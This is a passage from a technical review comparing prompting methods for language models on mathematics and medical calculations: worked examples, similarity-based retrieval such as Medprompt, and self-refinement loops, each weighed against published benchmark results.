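School mathematics is a different case because its methods appear many times in recent models' training data. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether worked examples still help with such problems. They used all 1,319 test problems from GSM8K and all 5,000 from MATH. The models included Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, Meta's Llama 3 series, with 1 to 70 billion, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and Mistral's Ministral 8B. All were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests.

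Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command that a script can find. The experiment therefore compared zero-shot chain of thought with the same prompt plus examples.

On GSM8K, Cheng and colleagues found that the prompt without examples scored higher than all the others once they changed the marking script to read the boxed answer. Eight worked examples had seemed to help under the standard script, which took the last number in a reply as the answer. Without examples, a model might box its answer and then write another number. In one case, the model correctly boxed 6 and the script recorded 12.

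They also replaced parts of the examples with "xxx" and scored the replies with the original script. Accuracy fell as they hid the questions, then the solutions, and then the closing phrase "So the answer is". With everything hidden, accuracy returned to the level of a prompt without examples. Keeping only the closing phrase still improved accuracy. The examples had mostly shown the models how to end a reply so that the script could read it.

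With the corrected script, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, including random choice, similarity to the new problem and a preference for long solutions. Most did no better than a prompt without examples, and some did worse. When they also varied the number of examples, a few settings beat the prompt without examples on GSM8K, but only by about 0.2 percentage points, or two or three problems. Nearly all did worse on MATH.

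Examples written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek-R1, generally worked better than the usual ones but only occasionally beat having no examples.

Some models did gain from examples, including the very small Llama 3.2 1B and two older models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these models had not learned to lay out a solution on their own, so the examples gave them intermediate steps.

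The same may be true of base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one such model, found that longer solved examples generally raised scores on 500 MATH problems, although the effect varied between models. On harder problems, examples could restrict how long a model reasoned, so the developers left them out. A worked example can therefore teach a method, mainly to models that have not already learned one.

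### Do models use the examples at all?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models largely ignore examples in mathematics. Their best evidence comes from tests in which they damaged the examples by replacing half of the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most settings, accuracy did not fall significantly. Qwen2.5-72B did as well or slightly better with half of the words replaced.

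They also examined attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. Qwen2.5-7B gave little weight to the examples and much more to the instructions and the new question. This evidence is weaker because the main analysis covers only one attention component on one randomly chosen problem. The model could also have copied a single important number from the examples even if their average weight was low.

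The researchers' own error counts suggest that "ignore" is too strong. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without examples and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 problems were in both sets. The researchers had removed the randomness from token selection, so the examples must have changed which problems the model solved. Almost any change to a prompt can do this, so the difference does not show that the model learned anything useful from the examples.

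### Why the medical and mathematical results differ

Llama 3.2 3B did best without examples on GSM8K and MATH, but one worked example raised its score on medical calculations from 3.1% to 17.1%. Only the medical example contained information the model needed and lacked. In the 2024 results, an example likewise helped GPT-4 much more with diagnosis scores than with physical measures.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*. They built 60 tasks from textbook formulas in five subjects. In each task, the model must infer a hidden quantity before it can compute the answer. For example, one task gives the model temperature readings from a cooling object. The model must work out how fast the object cools, then predict when it will reach 30°C. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote out its reasoning in every condition. The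 averages below weight the five subjects equally.

| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy | Range across subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 55.3–88.3% |
| Ten with the same formula, inputs and answers only | 71.8% | 59.8–85.2% |
| Ten with full working, but a different task from the same subject | 72.3% | 62.2–85.6% |
| Ten with full working for the same task | 99.2% | 98.6–99.7% |

Worked examples from other tasks showed the model how to extract values, state a formula and do the arithmetic, but they did not raise its average score. Worked examples from the same task brought the score close to 100%. Jang and colleagues point out that the same-task condition measures copying a procedure rather than recalling knowledge. That is a fair objection when testing what a model knows, but it matters less to a user who wants the right answer and can supply the procedure.

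This also explains why MedCalc-Bench's one-shot prompts work so well, since each example uses the same calculator as the question, which puts it in the last row of the table. A solved problem from a different calculator would show the same format and general method, but the results in the third row suggest it would add little.

### Examples that displace a known formula

The second row of the table doesn't show the large differences between subjects. Even a single example that gave the answer without the working lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy in economics and raised it in geoscience.

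| Number of examples | Economics | Geoscience | Chemistry | Physics | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 55.3% | 66.0% | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 76.4% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 74.7% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 86.1% | 70.8% |
| 10 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 59.8% | 85.2% | 72.5% |
| 20 | 74.2% | 66.4% | 61.1% | 83.6% | 71.7% |

In an economics task about two competing firms, the model without examples recalled the formula for consumers' benefit and correctly calculated 1,481.5. With ten correct examples, it didn't use the formula. It took the two examples whose quantities were closest to the new one, drew a straight line between their answers and got 1,544.8, which was too high because the true relationship is a curve.

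In a geoscience task about settling sediment, the model without examples recalled the right law but subtracted a change in depth that it should have added under the question's convention. Ten examples showed it the convention, and its accuracy rose from 26% to 100%. Other gains in geoscience are less reassuring, since 32% of the correct answers given with examples lacked a correct derivation.

Economics scores fell and geoscience scores rose in all four models that Jang and colleagues tested. They also had GPT-4o sort GPT-5.2's solutions by approach, and its labels matched human annotators' labels on 96 of 100. With ten examples, the share of solutions derived purely from a known formula fell in every subject, by 6 to 20 percentage points. It fell about as much in economics, where that approach worked well, as in geoscience, where it often did not.

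Examples that show the working reduce this risk because they state the formula, so the model does not have to infer it from the numbers. For the sodium problem, this is a good reason to include the line with 0.024 and the subtraction as well as the inputs and the answer.

### Hundreds of fixed examples

If one example helps, a few hundred might help more. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht, 2026) compared prompts containing 100, 200 or 300 fixed examples with prompts containing none. It tested GPT-4o-mini on 200 questions from each of six datasets. The examples paired questions with answers, and the prompts asked for short replies without explanations, so the study tested direct answers.

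| Dataset | No examples | 100 examples | 200 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 54.5% | 62.5% | 60.5% | 58.5% |
| Logical fallacies | 78.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Navigation instructions | 66.5% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 71.5% |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 90.0% | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Social situations | 77.5% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 78.0% |
| Fact checking | 80.5% | 81.5% | 86.5% | 85.5% |
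| Average | 74.5% | 76.9% | 77.8% | 76.9% |

The average gain was 2 to 3 points, and increasing the number of examples from 100 to 300 added nothing. The passage questions, which already contain all the information needed to answer them, did best without examples. This fits the idea that examples help mainly when the question lacks needed information.

Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best settings on any dataset where they could compare them. This doesn't show whether examples help, because the two best settings often both included examples. The largest gain in mathematics was 8 points, or 16 questions. It would be significant at the usual 5% level if the two prompts differed in correctness on fewer than about 60 of the 200 questions, but the paper does not report that number. The study tested only one model, which was already old in 2026.

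### Copying and other failures

A worked example can also lower accuracy when a model treats the new problem as if it were the example. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave small reasoning models long, high-quality solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and three examples lowered it by up to 35. On GPQA, one example lowered it by 1 to 5 points and three by 4 to 8. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its smallest drop is about two problems. Still, every model they tested did worse on both tests.

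In one case, the new problem asked for ways to choose chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides. The example problem didn't allow any two neighbouring items to be chosen, and the model applied this stricter rule to the chairs, so it solved a different problem. In other cases, models copied the example's intermediate steps almost word for word, or even its conclusion. Removing the example before the model wrote its final answer recovered some of the lost accuracy, but models still did worse than with no example.

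*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) also found that ordinary worked examples significantly lowered the accuracy of models specialised in reasoning. Its explanation is that an example guides a model but also distracts it, because the model has to adapt to the example's style and format. A model that needs no guidance is therefore only distracted.

A model could make a similar error in a medical calculation by using the example's sodium of 130 instead of the patient's 127, or the example's Hillier factor when the new question asks for the older factor. With an example from the same calculator, Llama 3.1 8B made about a third fewer wrong-value errors, which suggests that copying values was not a major problem. The judge did not record where the remaining wrong values came from, so some may still be copies.

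Results can also depend on which examples a prompt contains and in what order. Jang and colleagues and Krazius and colleagues both cite earlier experiments in which these choices had large effects. Order does not matter in a one-shot prompt, but the choice of example still does. An example whose patient has a glucose below 100 would show the correction lowering the sodium, which could confuse a model more than it helps. Neither Khandekar and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how one-shot scores would change with a different solved problem from the same calculator.

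## What happens when the examples are chosen by similarity?

The worked examples on MedCalc-Bench helped largely because someone had matched them to the right calculator. Retrieval chooses examples by text similarity instead, which works well when problems with similar wording also have similar solutions. In medical calculations, however, two notes can have almost the same wording but need different formulas.

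### Nearest neighbours as examples

In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3 depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, accuracy ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of examples. They then used kNN retrieval, which automatically selects the examples most similar to each input.

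On 100 factual questions, GPT-3 got 46% right with the ten most similar examples and 31% with the ten least similar. Random examples are a stronger baseline than the least similar ones, but on film reviews GPT-3 still scored higher with the most similar examples (92.0%) than with random ones (88.0% on average). Using the majority label of the similar examples as the answer, without GPT-3, gave 50.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing, so GPT-3 was doing more than copying their labels.

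### The Medprompt algorithm

Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, built this search into Medprompt, a larger method for GPT-4. They tested how well a general model could do on multiple-choice medical exams without further training. Medprompt's preparation stage runs once, and its answering stage runs for every new question.

Preparation:

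1. Convert each question in a training set, where the right answers are known, into an embedding.
2. Have GPT-4 write a chain of thought and a final answer for each question.
3. Compare that answer with the key. If it is right, store the question, its embedding, the chain of thought and the answer. If it is wrong, discard the question.

Answering:

4. Convert the new question into an embedding and find the five stored questions with the highest cosine similarity to it.
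5. Put those five questions and their chains of thought in the prompt, followed by the new question with its options in a random order. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought and an answer. Repeat until there are five answers, shuffling the options each time.
6. Return the most frequent answer.

Shuffling the options helps because GPT-4 tends to slightly favour certain positions in the list. If it favours option B when unsure, each shuffle puts a different answer in that position, and the vote cancels much of the effect.

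### How much did similarity contribute?

MedQA is a set of 1,273 four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% on it with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra training on medical questions, had scored 86.5% with a method that took up to 44 model calls per question, compared with five for Medprompt.

Nori and colleagues added the parts of Medprompt one at a time to measure what each contributed. Chain of thought raised the score by about 3.4 points, and the examples and the shuffled vote each raised it by about 2.2. The parts interact, so a different order would have given different figures, and the researchers call the order they chose subjective.

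Another of their comparisons suggests that choosing examples by similarity mattered less than the rest of the method. GPT-4 scored 86.9% with five fixed examples that included its own reasoning, and no vote. The full method, which adds the vote and the search for similar examples, scored 3.3 points higher. If the vote accounted for 2.2 of those points, the search accounted for about one. Using 20 examples and 11 answers per question raised the score to 90.6%, a gain of about five questions, which could easily be chance.

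Wang and colleagues used only this search, with three examples, on medical calculations. The search seems to have contributed less on MedQA than the other parts of Medprompt. Nori and colleagues suggested ways to combine several free-text answers, but they tested Medprompt only on multiple-choice questions.

### Similar patients, different formulas

Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b with n numbers each, it is

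cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The result is 1 when the two point in exactly the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Doubling every number in an embedding changes nothing, because only the direction counts.

Real embeddings often have more than a thousand numbers, and a single number rarely has a meaning that people can interpret. The invented embeddings below have three numbers, which measure how much a text is about a diabetic foot, pancreatitis and blood chemistry, respectively.

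| Problem | Calculation needed | Embedding | Similarity to the new problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: man, 57, diabetic foot, very high glucose | Corrected sodium | (4, 0, 3) | |
| Stored A: man, 61, infected diabetic foot | Anion gap | (3, 0, 4) | 0.96 |
| Stored B: woman, 34, pancreatitis, very high glucose | Corrected sodium | (0, 3, 4) | 0.48 |

All three embeddings have a length of 5, so the denominator is 25 for both problems. For A, the numerator is 4 × 3 + 0 × 0 + 3 × 4 = 24, which gives a similarity of 0.96. For B, it is 4 × 0 + 0 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 12, which gives 0.48. The search picks A, so the prompt shows the model how to subtract chloride and bicarbonate from sodium but leaves out problem B, which contains the factor of 0.024.

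The search worked as intended, because A's story is closer. On an exam like MedQA, similar stories often involve the same disease and so require the same knowledge. But in a calculation, a dozen different formulas could apply to the same patient.

The outcome depends on which text the program embeds. Notes in MedCalc-Bench average about 530 words, and the question in the sodium problem has 14. If the program embeds the note and the question together, the question makes up less than 3% of the text, so the match will probably depend on the story. If it embeds only the question, problem B becomes the nearest neighbour, because both questions ask for a corrected sodium by the Hillier equation.

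Wang and colleagues do not specify which text they embedded or which stored problems they searched. An obvious pool would be the 10,053 training problems that Khandekar and colleagues released with the benchmark, an average of about 180 for each calculator. A pool that large would almost always contain an example with the right formula, and the difficulty would be ranking it first.

The error counts suggest that the search often failed to do this. Llama 3.1 8B made about 60% more formula errors with retrieval than with an example from the right calculator. If the program had compared only the questions, nearly all the retrieved examples would have come from the right calculator, and the two counts should have been closer. Wang and colleagues explain the result by saying that "noisy retrieved examples dilute key signals", but they did not test this separately. Length could contribute to the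 dilution, since three notes of average size would put about 1,600 words about other patients before the real patient's note.

The results by medical specialty also fit the idea that the search matches stories. On 40 clinical pharmacology problems, retrieval did as well as the worked example. These are probably the benchmark's short dosage notes, where similar text usually means the same calculation. On 219 kidney problems, the model solved 169 with a worked example, 87 with chain of thought and only 15 with retrieval. Several kidney formulas use the same inputs, such as creatinine, age and sex, so a similar example can easily use a different formula. But 15 is so low that a fault in the run may explain part of the result.

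Scoring rules create a similar risk. For patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, doctors use CHA₂DS₂-VASc to estimate the risk of a stroke and HAS-BLED to estimate the risk of serious bleeding. Both scores count age, high blood pressure and a previous stroke, and notes for the two describe the same kind of patient. But a previous stroke is worth two points in CHA₂DS₂-VASc and only one in HAS-BLED. An example from the wrong score would show the model a plausible but wrong number of points for a criterion that the new patient meets. This may be one reason retrieval did worse than chain of thought on rule-based problems for most models.

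Looking up the formula, as MedRaC does, avoids these problems because the stored texts contain no patient stories for the search to match. With each embedding model that Wang and colleagues tried, the right formula came first in at least 94% of searches. But the test was probably small. All the reported percentages are multiples of 1/55, which suggests that they ran one search for each of the 55 calculators.

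### Neighbours with wrong solutions

A similar example can also call for the right method but contain a wrong solution. In *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a model writes its own worked examples and nobody checks them. For each word problem in MultiArith, a program picked other questions from the set, either at random or by similarity, and a version of GPT-3 wrote the solutions that were used as examples. For GSM8K and AQuA, a set of algebra questions, the researchers used training problems that already had annotated solutions.

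| Examples in the prompt | MultiArith, solutions by GPT-3 | GSM8K, annotated solutions | AQuA, annotated solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7% | 40.7% | 33.5% |
| Random questions | 86.2% | 47.6% | 36.2% |
| Similar questions | 82.8% | 48.0% | 39.7% |

When the examples came with annotated solutions, similar questions worked at least as well as random ones. When GPT-3 wrote the solutions itself, similar questions worked worse than random ones, though still better than no examples. Zhang and colleagues call this problem "misleading by similarity". GPT-3 failed 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions when given no examples. Of those 128, it still failed 25.8% with random examples and 46.9% with similar ones.

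In one case, a chef has to cook 15 potatoes, has already cooked 8, and needs 9 minutes for each. The question is how long the rest will take, so the answer is 7 × 9 = 63 minutes. The retrieved examples included two nearly identical questions about chefs and potatoes, both with wrong solutions that GPT-3 had generated. One solution gave the time for all 13 potatoes, 78 minutes, instead of the 48 minutes for the remaining eight. The other, for 9 potatoes, made the same mistake. With these examples in the prompt, GPT-3 gave the time for all 15 potatoes, 135 minutes. With random examples it answered 63, even though one of them also contained a wrong solution.

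The mistakes were concentrated in certain kinds of question. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the 600 questions into eight groups by their embeddings, GPT-3 failed 52.3% of the questions in the worst group, compared with 21.3% overall. A new question from that group will tend to get several wrong examples, which are likely to share the same mistake. The researchers' solution, Auto-CoT, takes one question from each group. This usually limits the prompt to one or two wrong examples out of eight, which did not harm overall accuracy.

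Medprompt reduces this danger by discarding solutions with wrong answers, but it checks only the final answer. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that faulty reasoning can still lead to the right option. Similarly, in a calculation, a wrong formula can give a result within the accepted tolerance. A filter with MedCalc-Bench's 5% tolerance would store the solution that reached a corrected sodium of 135.432 by a wrong formula, and a later search could then present that formula as a correct example.

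Retrieved examples can mislead a model even when their solutions are correct. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang and colleagues describe copying failures that happened with high-quality solutions. Their explanation is that when an example and a new question share a lot of wording, the model often treats them as the same problem. Searching for similar text favours such examples.

### Medprompt on clinical decisions

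Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested Medprompt on clinical decisions that involve no formula. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking switched off, and Llama 3.3 70B on 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went through successive stages of care, from listing possible diagnoses to choosing a treatment. They compared a version of Medprompt that used three similar cases as examples with one that used three cases chosen at random.

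Prompting with similar cases raised GPT-4o's score on choosing diagnostic tests, the hardest stage, from 30.8% to 50.7%. Llama gained 17.9 points and Gemini 13.5. The same method lowered GPT-4o's score on listing possible diagnoses from 71.1% to 56.0%. Similar cases did not reliably work better than random ones, and few of the differences in the study were statistically significant.

The comparison between similar and random cases was weak because the pool of examples was small. About 30% of the cases at each stage served as examples, roughly 11 for the possible diagnoses and six for the diagnostic tests. With a pool of six, three cases chosen at random will usually include one or two of the three most similar ones.

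The drop in diagnosis scores is also hard to attribute to the retrieved examples. Both versions of Medprompt combined examples with chain of thought and a vote over shuffled options, and the version with random examples also did worse at some stages. The researchers filled the example pool with cases that the model had solved by chain of thought and moved the cases it had failed to the test set. This made the test harder, perhaps more so for Medprompt, which relies on chain of thought, than for the plain prompt. The score was the share of correct options that the model selected, with no penalty for extra ones, so a shorter list could score lower even if it was more precise.

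Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that long prompts may distract a model from the patient it is being asked about, and that closely matched examples may leave out other useful ways of reasoning. Their data are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out the others.

### Searching by method instead of wording

The ideal search would rank problems by how their solutions work. Researchers have studied this mainly in competition mathematics, where problems worded very differently can share a method. *MathNet* (Alshammari et al., 2026) gives the example of x² + y² = 1 and √(a² + b²) = 1, which are equivalent because both describe a circle of radius 1. Embedding models often rank x + y = 1, a straight line, as closer to the first equation because it looks more like it.

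Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, measured how often this happens. They took 500 reworded competition problems and searched a collection of 117,088 for the originals. Every reworded problem also had decoys, which kept the wording but changed the mathematics.

| Embedding model | Amount of rewording | Original ranked first | Original in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | Light | 12.2% | 97.6% |
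| Google's Gemini | Heavy | 0.0% | 55.4% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | Light | 8.6% | 95.2% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 | Heavy | 0.0% | 21.0% |

In one search, a problem identical to the query except for a reversed inequality had a cosine similarity of 0.860, while the true equivalent, with its variables renamed, had 0.821 and ranked fourth. The zeros are partly due to the decoys, which were designed to rank above the true equivalents. But Rashid and Kellis found a similar weakness in searches of household task records, which contained no decoys. The best embedding model found a record of the right kind of task 75.4% of the time when the match could involve the same object as the query, but 17.8% of the time when the object had to be different. Chance would give 15.3%.

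A second step can correct some of these retrieval errors. Rashid and Kellis gave the top ten results to a language model and asked it to pick the best match. In mathematics, this recovered between 5% and 63% of the cases where the right problem was in the top ten but not first. Results varied widely among the three models they tried, and the model that did best on light rewording did worst on heavy rewording.

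*SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva et al., 2026) compared solutions directly. A language model summarised the main idea of each of 283,000 solutions in at most 30 words, leaving out calculation details. Problems became candidates for a match if their summaries shared many words or their topics were close, and a language model then judged how relevant each candidate was. The researchers used these judgments to test search methods that are given only the problems. Embedding models trained for reasoning did best, but all the methods did poorly in algebra and calculus, where much of the content is in symbols.

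For the sodium problem, such a summary might be "correct measured sodium for high glucose with the Hillier factor", which would match problem B but not problem A. But a new problem has no solution to summarise, so a model must first guess the method. This is usually easy in a medical calculation, because the question names the quantity and often the equation, whereas Olympiad problems rarely give such clues.

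Choosing examples by similar wording is sometimes enough. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) notes that many mathematics benchmarks reuse the same templates and formulas, so a plain search already finds a useful solution. In one case, the search found an almost identical problem about stocks, dividends and interest. In another, however, a question connected with space retrieved examples about the Apollo missions that lacked the knowledge needed to answer it. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that similarity ignores what the model already knows, and proposes choosing examples by the topics they cover.

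Retrieving better examples helps only if the model needs them. Alshammari and colleagues paired 35 olympiad problems with related ones chosen by experts. The related problems helped when they had the same structure as the new one, with gains of up to 12%, or about four problems, for one DeepSeek model. Rashid and Kellis gave a later DeepSeek model 210 problems with the ideal match and its solution, with a deliberately bad match, or with no example. Accuracy with the ideal match was statistically indistinguishable from accuracy with the bad one. The model solved 69.5% of the problems without any example, and nearly all its failures came from running out of tokens. When it finished an answer, it was right at least 97% of the time, so there was almost no room for a better example to help.

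## Can a model improve a calculation by criticising it?

Self-refinement adds only the model's own comments on its first answer to the prompt, whereas worked and retrieved examples add outside information. On mathematics, self-refinement has rarely raised accuracy by much, and a majority vote over fresh attempts has usually done better for the same number of tokens. Self-refinement works better when an answer is easier to check than to find, or when something outside the model checks it.

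### The Self-Refine loop

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that most later work tests. It uses one prompt to get an answer, a second to get criticism of that answer (the feedback prompt) and a third to get a rewrite (the refinement prompt).

The refinement prompt includes every earlier draft and criticism, so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends when the criticism contains a stopping signal, such as a high enough score, or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds (at most four in these experiments). The last draft is the final answer.

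The feedback prompt also contains examples of useful criticism, which identifies a fault and proposes a change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, useful criticism would be that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 could replace it.

Madaan and colleagues tried the loop on seven tasks. The table gives GPT-4's results on five of them.

| Task | Score | First answer | After Self-Refine |
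|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the sentiment of a text | Judges' preference | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Reply in a conversation | Judges' preference | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Write a sentence using up to 30 given concepts | Concepts included | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Make a program faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Solve school mathematics problems | Right answers | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The two older models in the study gained almost nothing on mathematics from criticising their own answers. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, and ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%. The problem was that ChatGPT rarely criticised its answers. Its feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if every answer it criticised was wrong, it missed at least three-quarters of its mistakes.

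Some of the gain on writing tasks came from a weak first prompt. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first prompt in the concepts task did not clearly ask for all the concepts, while the feedback prompt asked which ones were missing. With the original prompts, the loop raised GPT-3.5's coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. With a first prompt that clearly asked for all the concepts, the first answer covered 81.8%, and the loop lowered this to 75.1%.

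### How many repairs does a revision need?

A revision can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let a be the accuracy before revision, f the share of right answers that the model spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second counts the wrong ones that the model repairs. Accuracy rises only if (1 − a)r is greater than af, which means

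r/f > a/(1 − a)

A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so criticising its own work lowers its accuracy unless it is at least nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it corrects 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, its accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. For a model that is right 40% of the time, the required ratio is only 0.67, and the same rates raise its accuracy to 42%.

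Revision is easiest to justify where a model often fails, as most of the models tested on MedCalc-Bench did. Even there, self-refinement raised GPT-4o's score by only 1.3 points, from 43.6%.

### Gains that depended on the answer key

Huang and colleagues examined why earlier studies had found that models could correct their own reasoning. In two of those studies, the program running the loop compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the answer was right. Because the model never revises a correct answer under this rule, f is zero and accuracy cannot fall. The rule also requires knowing the answer in advance.

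They ran the loop on GSM8K with and without the answer key, for up to two rounds. GPT-3.5 answered every question, and the other models answered a random sample of 200.

| Model | First answer | One round | Two rounds | Loop stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | not tested |
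| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

Without the answer key, every model was less accurate after criticising its work than on its first attempt. GPT-4 ended with 13 fewer correct answers out of 200. Because 95.5% of its first answers were right, it would have had to correct wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones to keep the same score.

One of GPT-3.5's failures involved a problem in which a man eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly worked out that he spends $75 in 30 days. When the next prompt told it to review its answer and find problems, it reported a mistake that did not exist.

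That prompt implies that there is a problem to find, so Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its score fell by only one question in 200. When they asked it to report any serious problems, its score fell by seven. Llama 2 lost at least 4 points after one round with each of the three wordings. Better wording reduced the losses, but none of the prompts produced a gain.

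In debate, several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds of debate, which used nine responses per question. A majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

### Where correction has helped

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed this research and found the same two flaws in many positive results. Some experiments used the answer key in the correction loop, and others used a weaker prompt for the first answer than for the correction. The survey found no reliable evidence that a model can correct itself through prompting alone in general tasks. According to the survey, models can usually rewrite an answer well when they have reliable feedback, but they struggle to produce that feedback on their own work.

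The exceptions are tasks in which checking is much easier than solving. In the Game of 24, a player combines four given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to make 24. Finding the combination can take many attempts, but checking one takes a single calculation. Checking can also be easier when the answer splits into parts. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York can check each name on its list separately.

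Most medical calculations lack this property. To check a corrected sodium of 137.248, a model could work backwards to the patient's glucose: 137.248 − 127 = 10.248, 10.248/0.024 = 427, and 427 + 100 = 527. This tests the arithmetic but takes about as much work as repeating the calculation. It would not reveal an error in the factor of 0.024, because the check uses the same factor.

Results from CorrectBench, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, are more favourable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested correction methods on about 100 problems from each of seven datasets and averaged the results over several models. The table shows three methods that use no outside help. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions that test its draft and answers them. In Reflexion, the model judges its attempt, writes down what went wrong, and tries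 again.

| Test | Plain prompt | Chain of thought | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification | Reflexion without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 67.6% |
| MATH | 75.1% | 72.6% | 81.8% | 79.3% | 65.0% |
| AQuA (algebra) | 61.2% | 60.2% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 48.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 18.6% | 16.5% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |

On GSM8K, asking for written steps did as well as criticism and took less computation. On MATH and AQuA, Self-Refine gained 7 to 8 points. The largest gain, on GPQA, is doubtful because the starting score was below the 25% that guessing would give if the questions kept their usual four options. Many of the first answers may therefore have failed because of something other than bad reasoning, such as a format that the marking program could not read.

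Tie and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification. On AQuA, the model repaired 36.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled 8.0% of its right ones. The ratio of these rates, 4.5, is barely above the 4.3 needed to break even at its starting accuracy of 81.3%, so the break-even formula gives a gain of about 0.2 points. On GPQA the rates were similar, at 31.6% and 8.1%, but the formula gives a gain of 19 points because the model started at 32.3% accuracy and had more wrong answers to repair.

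The main results include no comparison with majority voting, and every correction method uses more tokens than a plain prompt. A method could therefore beat the plain prompt and still gain less from the extra tokens than majority voting would.

### Criticism against more attempts at equal cost

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared each method with a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, counting every critique, reflection and discarded draft. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on 150 questions from GSM8K and 150 from MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

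To score majority voting at every token count, Mirzaei had each model write 16 independent solutions to each question, then repeatedly drew groups of 1 to 16 of them and recorded how often the majority was right and how many tokens the group used. This gives a curve of voting accuracy against tokens used, and Mirzaei compares each method with the point on the curve at the same token count. With Self-Refine, the 7B model wrote 1,374 tokens per GSM8K question, enough for nearly five independent solutions of about 285 tokens each.

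The study tested seven methods. Four ask the model to inspect its own output or that of its copies: Self-Refine with three rounds, Reflexion, debate, and choosing the best of eight solutions. Mirzaei added a version of Reflexion that always retries. The remaining two, chain of thought and writing a plan first, use one attempt. The study tested the 7B model with only four of the seven methods, which makes 36 comparisons in total.

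No method was reliably better than the vote in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method was reliably worse after a statistical correction for testing several methods on the same questions, and in two it was still reliably worse after a stricter correction across all 36. The design can reliably detect differences of about 5 to 6 points, so it could have missed a small benefit.

| Model and test | One chain of thought | Self-Refine | Majority vote at Self-Refine's cost |
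|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
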